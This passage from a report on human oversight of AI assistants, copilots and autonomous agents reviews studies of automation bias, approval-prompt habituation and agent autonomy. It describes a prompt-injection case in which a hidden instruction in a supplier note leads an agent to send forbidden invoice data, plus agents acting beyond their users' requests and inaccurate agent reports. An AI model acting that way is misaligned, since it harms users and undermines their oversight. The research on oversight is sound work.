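Asking is better than staying silent when 0.8*p* − 0.1 > 0, which means *p* is above 0.125. Acting is better than asking when 3*p* − 2 > 0.8*p* − 0.1, which means *p* is above about 0.86. The system should ask when *p* is between those thresholds, even though acting is better than silence once *p* is above about 0.67.

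The upper threshold depends heavily on how bad a mistake is. If an unwanted action has a value of −20 instead of −2, the expected value of acting is 21*p* − 20, which is higher than that of asking only when *p* is above about 0.985.

| Probability that she wants it | Silence | Asking | Acting, if a mistake costs 2 | Acting, if a mistake costs 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | −0.06 | −1.85 | −18.95 |
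| 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.50 | −9.50 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

A suggestion engine never acts on its own, however likely its suggestion is to be right. When mistakes do little harm, this wastes some of the user's time. At a probability of 0.95, the clerk loses 0.19 each time the assistant asks before filing an email under "complaints" instead of just filing it. When a mistake means paying the wrong customer, the designer gives up almost nothing by ruling out action, because few systems can distinguish a probability of 0.97 from 0.99.

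The lower threshold depends on how much a needless question bothers her. If she is concentrating and an unwanted suggestion is worth −0.5 to her instead of −0.1, asking is worth 1.2*p* − 0.5, and the system should stay silent until *p* is about 0.42. Horvitz also found that people wanted more time with a long email before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering it.

JetBrains has tested something close to raising the lower threshold. De Moor and colleagues gave some developers a filter that hid suggestions they would probably reject, and compared them with developers who had none. The share of displayed suggestions that developers accepted was 33% to 48% higher with the filter, depending on the programming language. But the share of their code that came from suggestions was 10% to 14% lower. That decrease wasn't statistically significant, with 62 to 151 users in each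 group. If it was real, the filter hid some suggestions that developers would have accepted, as well as many that they wouldn't.

### What an acceptance rate leaves out

Developers accept about 31% of the suggestions that JetBrains shows them, and de Moor and colleagues cite 27.5% for GitHub Copilot in 2022. These rates are not good evidence that developers are using their judgement. JetBrains counts an acceptance whenever a developer presses Tab, even if she hasn't read the code, the code is wrong, or she deletes it a minute later. She may also reject a suggestion without judging it, because she was typing something else. And a company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions, as JetBrains did.

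Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, studied about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company had accepted or rejected. Acceptance was related to how often the developer, and others on the same project, had accepted suggestions in the past. The length of a suggestion and its similarity to the code before it made no significant difference. They then trained a model to predict each decision before the developer saw the suggestion. On a balanced set of acceptances and rejections, it was right 92% of the time, although none of its inputs described the code in the suggestion.

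This may have a more innocent explanation than developers accepting suggestions out of habit. A developer who writes routine code probably gets good suggestions every day and has good reason to accept them. Jiang and colleagues also could not measure whether a suggestion matched what the developer was trying to do, which they consider the most critical factor. Quality may still show up indirectly in their data. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, and the company's explanation is that its model, trained on older data, gives less useful suggestions as the software around it changes.

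Logs like these can't show how often people accept *wrong* suggestions unless somebody knows which ones were wrong.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers call excessive reliance on automated advice *automation bias*. Some of the clearest evidence of it comes from medicine, where they can plant an error in the advice and compare each answer with a known diagnosis.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results of a randomized trial whose protocol appears in *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). Forty-four physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference material, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.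 Half the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The physicians didn't have to open or follow the recommendations, so they were using a suggestion engine. However, the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from the lack of good advice rather than from harm done by the bad advice.

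In the British study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience examined 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later, they examined the same cases with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

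In these cases the harm came from a missing suggestion. The system did not mark the cancer, and readers seem to have taken that as a sign that there was nothing to find. Eye-tracking data fit this explanation, though the difference was small. Readers fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. They were evidently willing to overrule the system's marks, since they cleared 39% of the healthy cases it wrongly marked, compared with 21% without AI.

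The value of 0 for silence is therefore too optimistic for any system that people rely on for warnings. Once the clerk expects her assistant to flag suspicious refund requests, an email without a flag looks safe to her. The size of this effect in ordinary screening is hard to estimate, because Taib and colleagues chose a test set in which almost a quarter of the cases were cancers the AI had missed, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* calls their work a pilot study.

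An earlier experiment found that experience only partly protects radiologists against wrong suggestions. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice because the AI was simulated.

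Experience helped more in a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. Experience may protect people from false alarms better than from missed findings, but the study had only nine readers.

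These results also affect Horvitz's calculation, where the value of −0.1 for asking is right only if the user refuses every action she doesn't want. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* describes a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases. If the clerk accepted a third of the actions she should refuse, the loss from an unwanted suggestion would be 0.1 for the interruption plus a third of the loss from the mistake. If a mistake means a loss of 2, the system should stay silent until *p* is about 0.52, instead of 0.125. For a loss of 20, the threshold is about 0.91. Careless checking can therefore turn a system that is right only half the time from useful to harmful.

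### Whether the user remains in control

The user of a suggestion engine can always refuse a suggestion, but this doesn't guarantee that she remains in control. Whether she has any reason to refuse depends on how much effort it takes her to read the suggestion.

Suppose the developer needs two minutes to check a thirty-line function and less than a second to accept it. Suppose also that one such function in twenty has a bug, which later takes her half an hour to find and fix. If she never checks, she spends an average of a minute and a half per function on bugs, so she saves time by not reading the code. A bug might also charge customers twice for their kettles. That would do much more harm than half an hour of lost work, but mostly to the shop, and probably not until after the day she accepts the function.

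Reading a suggestion takes the least effort when the developer already knows what she wants. De Moor and colleagues summarize research that distinguishes *acceleration*, in which developers know what they want to write and use suggestions to get there faster, from *exploration*, in which they rely on the tool for possible approaches. In acceleration, the developer can compare the suggestion with the code she had in mind, while in exploration she has to work out from scratch whether it is right. Switching between the two takes mental effort, and developers often respond by accepting a suggestion and leaving the checking for later. Some novices slowly accept one suggestion after another, and others follow suggestions that don't quite fit and end up in a long cycle of debugging.

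A developer can reasonably accept code first and test it later, because it is only text in a file until she releases it. The clerk doesn't get that chance if accepting a drafted reply also sends it, and neither does someone who approves a copilot's actions out of habit.

Users may accept even a short suggestion without enough thought. In Microsoft's tutorial for Copilot, the developer types a comment that describes a method "to add two numbers", then starts a function named subtractNumbers. Any code Copilot suggests will contradict either the comment or the name, and a developer who presses Tab as instructed may not notice.

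*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI's output more as it becomes harder to verify. Adding an explanation doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. Careful users who reject most suggestions still spend time reading them. AuntMinnie reports that the breast-screening readers took 25 seconds over a case with no marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more. They had to look at a mark before they could dismiss it.

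The user therefore has real control over a one-line completion that she could have typed herself, but mostly nominal control over a long suggestion that she couldn't have written and has no time to study. Designers can help by making suggestions easier to check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general benchmark accuracy and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light, based on the average of three different language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the traffic light is itself a suggestion, and the average score can't show how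 physicians respond when the light is green for a wrong diagnosis.

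## Copilots: shared work and approval prompts

A copilot promises to do much of the work, and to do nothing consequential without the user's informed agreement. Software can guarantee agreement by waiting for a click, but the agreement is informed only if the user knows what is about to happen and whether it is what she asked for. She can ignore a suggestion engine when she doesn't understand a suggestion. A copilot stops until she answers, so wanting the work to continue gives her a reason to say yes, whatever the action is.

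### Five controls and what they assume

A copilot's interface typically includes a plan the user can edit, a view of progress, a comparison of each proposed change with the original, approval prompts, and a way to take over. Each control works only if the user understands something the screen may not show.

To edit a plan usefully, a user has to know how the plan turns into actions. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) built an assistant for everyday tasks that lists its plan as numbered steps. Users could add, delete, rewrite or split steps before anything ran. The assistant turned each main step into exactly one action. One plan put buying euros and selling dollars in the same step, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know this rule, but the assistant carried out only one of the two transactions.

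Agents display their progress in different ways. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent products. Some listed the steps and linked each one to a screenshot, some combined a log with screenshots and a slider, and some only replayed the screenshots. Users need to know how much of the display is a record of what the agent did and how much is the agent's own description. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 67% said they checked an agent's logs or reasoning, and 62.6% had doubts about whether agents did what they claimed. One interviewee steps in whenever an agent reports a change without showing it to him.

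A code editor typically marks deleted lines in one colour and new ones in another, so the developer can judge the proposed change itself. She still has to understand the code, and the comparison covers only files. A command that deletes customer records or reads a password may not change any code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than the others, perhaps because the heaviest users hear of more incidents and face more prompts.

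An approval prompt asks the user to allow one action before it runs. The user needs to know what the action will do, but many prompts show only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports from users of AI agents. In 31 of them, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

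Takeover lets the user stop the agent and do the next part herself. Users of He and colleagues' assistant chose the right action and filled in the details themselves 445 times, and wrote feedback on an action 254 times. To take over safely, the user has to know what the agent has already done, or she may repeat a refund it has already paid. She also has to know when to check. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said that being able to take control still left them uncertain about this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69.2% of respondents interrupt, redirect or stop agents while they work, which they can do only if they are already watching.

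### What a prompt has to show

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the user allows the agent to send files, and the file name is unremarkable. The approval prompt doesn't show that the file contains the full invoice rows, which she told the agent not to send.

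The example comes from Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one design to make 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
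| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence stated than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

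For the clerk at the online shop, a better prompt would show the customer's email next to the order, so she could notice if they didn't match. But a developer who answers 120 prompts a day would spend about 33 minutes reading them if they gave short descriptions, and about 66 minutes if they stated the consequences. Even with the best design, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

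### One dangerous command among routine ones

Those volunteers knew that their job was to approve or deny requests. People who are trying to get coding done pay less attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this. The company ran the test as it prepared to replace most of the prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check by default.

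Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The automated check, in which a separate model reviews the action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

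Requiring approval from both the testers and the automated check would have raised the catch rate only slightly, from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. Testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%, while the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like *habituation*, in which people stop paying attention to a warning because it has so often turned out to be harmless. But Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Habituation within a session also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands early on, though they may have brought the habit of ignoring warnings from other software.

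A similar change appears over months when people review finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly judged changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half, and comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Reviewers of human-written changes in the same projects became less likely to approve over the period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the extra approvals. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

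Developers describe themselves as more careful than the hired testers were in Anthropic's test. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some may really be more careful than the testers, since they work on their own code, but people can also overestimate how thoroughly they read a request.

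### Approvals, rejected plans and flagged sessions

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use, and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. The figure alone is weak evidence, because attentive users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every prompt were safe.

When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so they can evidently say no when they have an opinion. But a developer who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily spotted a danger. She may just want the checkout page fixed in a different way. A plan contains many choices she could dislike, whereas a request to list a folder contains almost none.

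Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and also graded how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. At a severity of 7 or above, which includes deleting rows from a live database, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of automatically checked ones. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

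These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each group had 63 sessions with serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones. The rates would again be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both groups had the same number of harmful sessions. Users also chose how to review their own sessions, and people who approve actions by hand may work on different projects from people who don't.

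The experiment with testers avoids most of these problems because the testers and the automated check judged the same commands. But Anthropic designed the experiment and reported the results, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that can work for hours without interruption. The testers also had no code or customers of their own to lose. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constantly asking people for confirmation doesn't make them behave safely. He also points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the automated check, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims.

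### What the catch rates would mean in practice

If a company's developers receive 20,000 prompts in a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, they will see 20 dangerous prompts. They would stop about 3 and approve about 17 at the testers' catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check, with its catch rate of 89%, would let about 2 through.

The developers would refuse many more than 3 prompts altogether. If they refused 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code users do, they would refuse 600, nearly all of them harmless. The automated check also blocks some harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in the company's own work, which would be about 80 in this example.

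Real rates could differ in either direction. The one-in-1,000 proportion is invented, and dangerous actions are often less obvious than the commands in the experiment. In the earlier account, the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. At that rate, about 3 of the 20 dangerous prompts would get through instead of 2.

People can also do much better than the testers did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount.

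| Who reviews the action | Share caught | Number that would pass, out of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 19 |
| Anthropic's testers overall | 13.6% | 17 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a short description | 45.0% | 11 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | 8 |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers with a stated consequence | 75.8% | 5 |
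| Anthropic's automated check on 52 real actions | 83% | 3 |
| Anthropic's automated check on the testers' commands | 89% | 2 |

The rows don't measure the same thing. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, as were 7 of 18 actions in Yan's, so participants had good reason to expect trouble. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a session, which is probably closer to a normal working day, though still too frequent to be realistic. But some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were mild. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The group blocked 68% of the other unrequested actions.

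### Approving the plan or approving the steps

If people reject 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, one option is to have them approve a plan once and leave the steps to the agent. He and colleagues tested user involvement in both planning and execution with 248 people. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, and others had to accept it. Some then approved or corrected each step, while others let the assistant carry out the whole plan. The six tasks included paying a credit card bill, setting an alarm and planning a trip. Three of the six original plans had faults.

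The table gives the average share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

| | Assistant carries out all the steps | User approves or corrects each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed plan | 54% | 53% |
| Plan the user can edit | 47% | 56% |

None of these overall differences was statistically significant, but editing helped in the currency task, where the plan had put two transactions into one step. The task never succeeded with the fixed plan, while 10% to 13% of users who could edit the plan got a correct result. Most people didn't notice the fault.

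Editing also damaged good plans. The original plan for the alarm was correct, and the assistant succeeded 95% of the time without user involvement. When participants could edit the plan but not the steps, it succeeded 75% of the time.

Control over the steps mattered most in the trip task. The plan was fine, but the assistant tended to select an itinerary that didn't match the request. With the plan fixed, it got the trip right 6% of the time by itself and 23% when users could correct each step. Overall, He and colleagues conclude that involvement in the steps helped more consistently than involvement in the plan. The evidence for this is thin, because the improvement was significant only in the trip task.

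Users also rarely distrust a plan that looks plausible. One plan for booking a television repair covered the request, but at least one of its steps called for the wrong action. Among participants who couldn't edit it, only 10% in one group and 3% in the other said they didn't trust it to produce a correct result. Even with a perfect plan, 235 of 717 tasks went wrong. In about half of these, the assistant chose the right actions but filled in a wrong detail, and in most of the others it failed to produce a valid action.

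The study used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, in a simulated environment. Current models would presumably make fewer mistakes, so users would have fewer faults to find and more chances to make a good plan worse. Participants also couldn't return to the plan once the steps had begun, so somebody who noticed halfway through the currency task that a transaction was missing couldn't add it.

Approving a plan therefore seems better for deciding what the user wants, and approving a step better for checking the details of an action. The clerk can agree to a plan to "refund the customer for the kettle" and still need to see that the assistant has entered $400 in the payment form instead of $40. She doesn't need to approve the step in which the assistant looks up the order. The most useful combination is probably a plan that the user can still change, with prompts for the few steps whose details matter.

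### Fewer prompts, or a person who decides

One argument for fewer prompts is the time they take. Zhou and colleagues treat the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. A user who checks too often wastes time on correct steps, but if she checks only at the end, an early mistake can ruin everything after it.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps of 20 seconds each, every step has a 2% chance of going wrong, and a check takes 15 seconds. The user checks after every *k* steps. If anything in that block has gone wrong, the agent repeats the whole block and gets it right. The time spent on checking and repeating, in seconds, is on average

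450/*k* + 600 × (1 − 0.98^*k*)

The first term is the time for 30/*k* checks at 15 seconds each. The second is the full 600 seconds of work multiplied by the chance that a block contains a mistake. The total is about 462 seconds with a check after every step, 288 with one check at the end, and 144 with a check every six steps.

Zhou and colleagues' own model is more complex but has the same kind of trade-off. In their experiment with 48 people, checks at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54% compared with a check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

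This reasoning assumes that the user notices mistakes and that the agent can redo the work. Neither assumption is safe for a payment, so prompts make the most sense before an action that is hard to reverse or that reaches outside the task. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that works roughly this way. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else or to submit a job. An edit elsewhere could change the agent's own permissions.

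Too many prompts can also reduce safety directly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who get tired and argues that asking them about more actions can let more dangerous ones through. Users may also turn off the prompts altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the user had let actions run without a prompt, and Anthropic says a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

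But cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people good at answering them. Even if fewer prompts kept developers as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, they would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. In Yan's second group, a model let 8 harmless actions through and prompted the user about the other 10, including all 7 that nobody had requested. This group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, compared with 59.6% for people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts are too few to wear anyone out, so the result is little evidence about fatigue, but it suggests that better-selected prompts don't necessarily lead people to make better decisions.

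A third group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than people who were asked to approve every action, by about 20 percentage points. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead did so because a participant had clicked "allow".

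Keeping a person involved also helps because she knows what she meant. In most of the mistakes examined in Anthropic's earlier account, the automated check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user could have said immediately whether she meant that. Anthropic concedes that for someone who approves every action carefully, handing the decision to the check is "arguably a regression", and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

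The case for fewer prompts is therefore strongest when developers spend the time saved on the prompts that remain. A developer spends 33 minutes on 120 short prompts. In that time, she could make about 59 decisions at the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers whose prompts stated the consequence. Most routine commands don't need her approval. She should still decide about deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and anything that goes beyond her request, because those depend on her intentions or are hard to undo.

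An employer can also check whether these decisions are good. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. It also suggests rotating people between tasks and separating the reviewer from anyone who benefits from an approval. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many emails she closes is a poor choice to approve refunds. The shop could put a refund for the wrong order in her queue once a week, with the payment disabled. If she approves three in a row, the manager can change the prompt or her workload before the shop loses any money.

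## Autonomous agents: acting first and reporting afterwards

On Friday evening, a clerk at an online shop has 100 emails from customers whose kettles arrived cracked, all from one faulty batch. She tells the shop's agent to refund everyone who sent a photograph of a crack, write to each of them, and have a report ready on Monday, and then she goes home. With a copilot, she would have had to stay and approve each refund. An autonomous agent issues the refunds without her approval, and she learns what it did from Monday's report.

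She can reasonably leave only if the agent will finish the job within its *scope*, meaning the actions, data and places she has authorized. It must also ask her when it should, stop if she tells it to, and report truthfully on what it did. If it fails, a stranger may have the money before she sees anything, whereas a suggestion engine that fails shows her a bad draft.

### The controls behind the promise

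Each part of the promise depends on a control in the product, and each control can fail even when the software works as designed.

| What the clerk relies on | The control | How it could let her down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stays within scope | Limits set beforehand | She caps each refund at $50 but not the number of refunds per customer |
| It asks when it should | Notifications | The question goes to an inbox that nobody opens at weekends |
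| She can see what it is doing | Activity log | The log has 600 entries and doesn't mark the unusual ones |
| It stops when told | Pause and stop | The agent starts nothing new, but the bank already has ten payments |
| She can reverse its mistakes | Undo | The order record goes back to normal and the money doesn't |
| It reports truthfully | Final report | "100 customers refunded" counts payments requested, not payments received |

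The limits are the only control here that can prevent a mistake while she is asleep. They are most reliable when software outside the model enforces them. If the payment system rejects anything above $50, the model can't pay out $400 by misreading an order. A limit written only in her instructions depends on the model following it.

An agent that needs an answer at two in the morning can wait, skip that customer or go ahead. If the whole job waits, most of the refunds may still be unpaid on Monday. When one refund doesn't depend on another, as here, it is usually better to skip the doubtful cases and ask about them together. If the agent goes ahead after ten minutes without a reply, it is at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless a human vetoes in time, which a sleeping clerk can't do.

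Stopping an agent takes time. If it pays a refund every five seconds and the user needs a minute to find the stop button, another 12 refunds go out. A pause is more useful than a full stop when the user only suspects a problem, because the agent can resume where it left off if nothing is wrong. After a full stop, the user may have to work out which customers the agent has already paid.

The log and the final report can look alike, but ordinary software usually writes the log as each action runs, while the model writes the report. If the agent matches a customer to the wrong order, its report will probably list that refund as correct, because nothing in the agent's own work contradicts this. The report can therefore be false without any attempt to deceive. The clerk can find the mistake only by checking something the agent didn't write, such as the customer's email or the bank statement.

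### What undo can't reach

For each kettle, the agent files the email under "cracked", marks the order as refunded, pays the customer and sends a reply. On Monday the clerk can reverse the first two, which are entries in the shop's own records, but not the payment or the reply, which have already gone to the customer. An undo button that changed the order back to "not refunded" would make matters worse, because the records would show that the shop still owed the customer $40.

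A designer can delay these actions to give the user time to check them. The agent could look up the orders and write the replies over the weekend but hold the replies and payments until ten on Monday morning, which would give the clerk an hour to read the report first. But customers would wait two days longer, and if the clerk also had to approve the payments, the system would be a copilot again.

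Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often AI agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. The company sampled nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent running on its models) and had its Claude model classify them. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible.

That figure is reassuring for agents in general, but a help desk shouldn't rely on it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and the sample overrepresents jobs with many small steps, such as repeated edits to a file. The shop's agent might read an email, look up the order, examine the photograph, check the refund policy, pay the refund and reply. The last two of those six steps can't be undone, which amounts to 200 of the 600 steps in the whole job. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions it sampled were real or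 part of a test.

### What 30 products offered at the end of 2025

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could choose their own tools and work with limited supervision. For each product, they filled in 45 fields from websites, documentation, demos and published papers, but they did not test how the agents behaved. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of them made substantive comments. The Index therefore mostly records declared autonomy, and some of the products will have changed since.

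Staufer and colleagues applied Feng and colleagues' five levels and found that most products covered a range of them. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT worked at L1 to L3 as ordinary chat assistants, because they carried out one set of actions and then waited for the next message. But a single product might offer ordinary chat at L1 and a "deep research" mode at L3 to L5. Some business platforms offered AI help at L1 or L2 while a customer was designing an agent. Once the agent was running, it often worked at L3 to L5, and a new email or a database change could start it with nobody present.

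Browser agents, which click and type on websites for the user, were at L4 to L5. Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet gave users no way to take part once the agent had started. ChatGPT Agent, which the Index classes as a chat product at L2 to L4, required approval for sensitive steps such as checkout. Staufer and colleagues point out that its single chat window covers everything from answering questions to acting on the web, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

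Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. They may well have an undocumented one, but a buyer can't count on it. Even at L5, the highest level of autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent has an emergency off switch, so an agent without one would give users less control than L5 does. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. If the clerk noticed one wrong refund on such a platform, she might have to halt the shop's delivery updates as well.

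Approval settings could also mislead users. When a customer created a Breeze agent in HubSpot, its actions required approval by default, but agents with automatic triggers could run in the background without approval.

Ten products showed a detailed trace of the agent's actions along with the model's reasoning, and six showed a summary of the reasoning without a detailed trace. Five had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live. Twelve either had no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached the *rate limit*, a cap on how much they can use the product. Such a notice indicates that the agent has been active but doesn't show what it did.

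### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's usage study also found that experienced users choose full auto-approval, where no action waits for the user, more often than newer users do. The study covers interactive sessions in Claude Code by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

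Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of Claude Code turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and half of all turns end within about 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action. This makes sense, since a user who approves every step can say no at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions anyway. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, because those who disliked the agent probably stopped using it. And the averages don't show whether the people who stopped approving each action were the ones who interrupted.

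Many interruptions had little to do with preventing a mistake. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions and found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users interrupted 9% of turns and left about 91% alone. That is fine if nothing was wrong with those turns, but the study did not measure how many they should have interrupted.

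In Anthropic's wider sample of agents, people were less involved in more complex tasks. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic expects both figures to be too high because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement.

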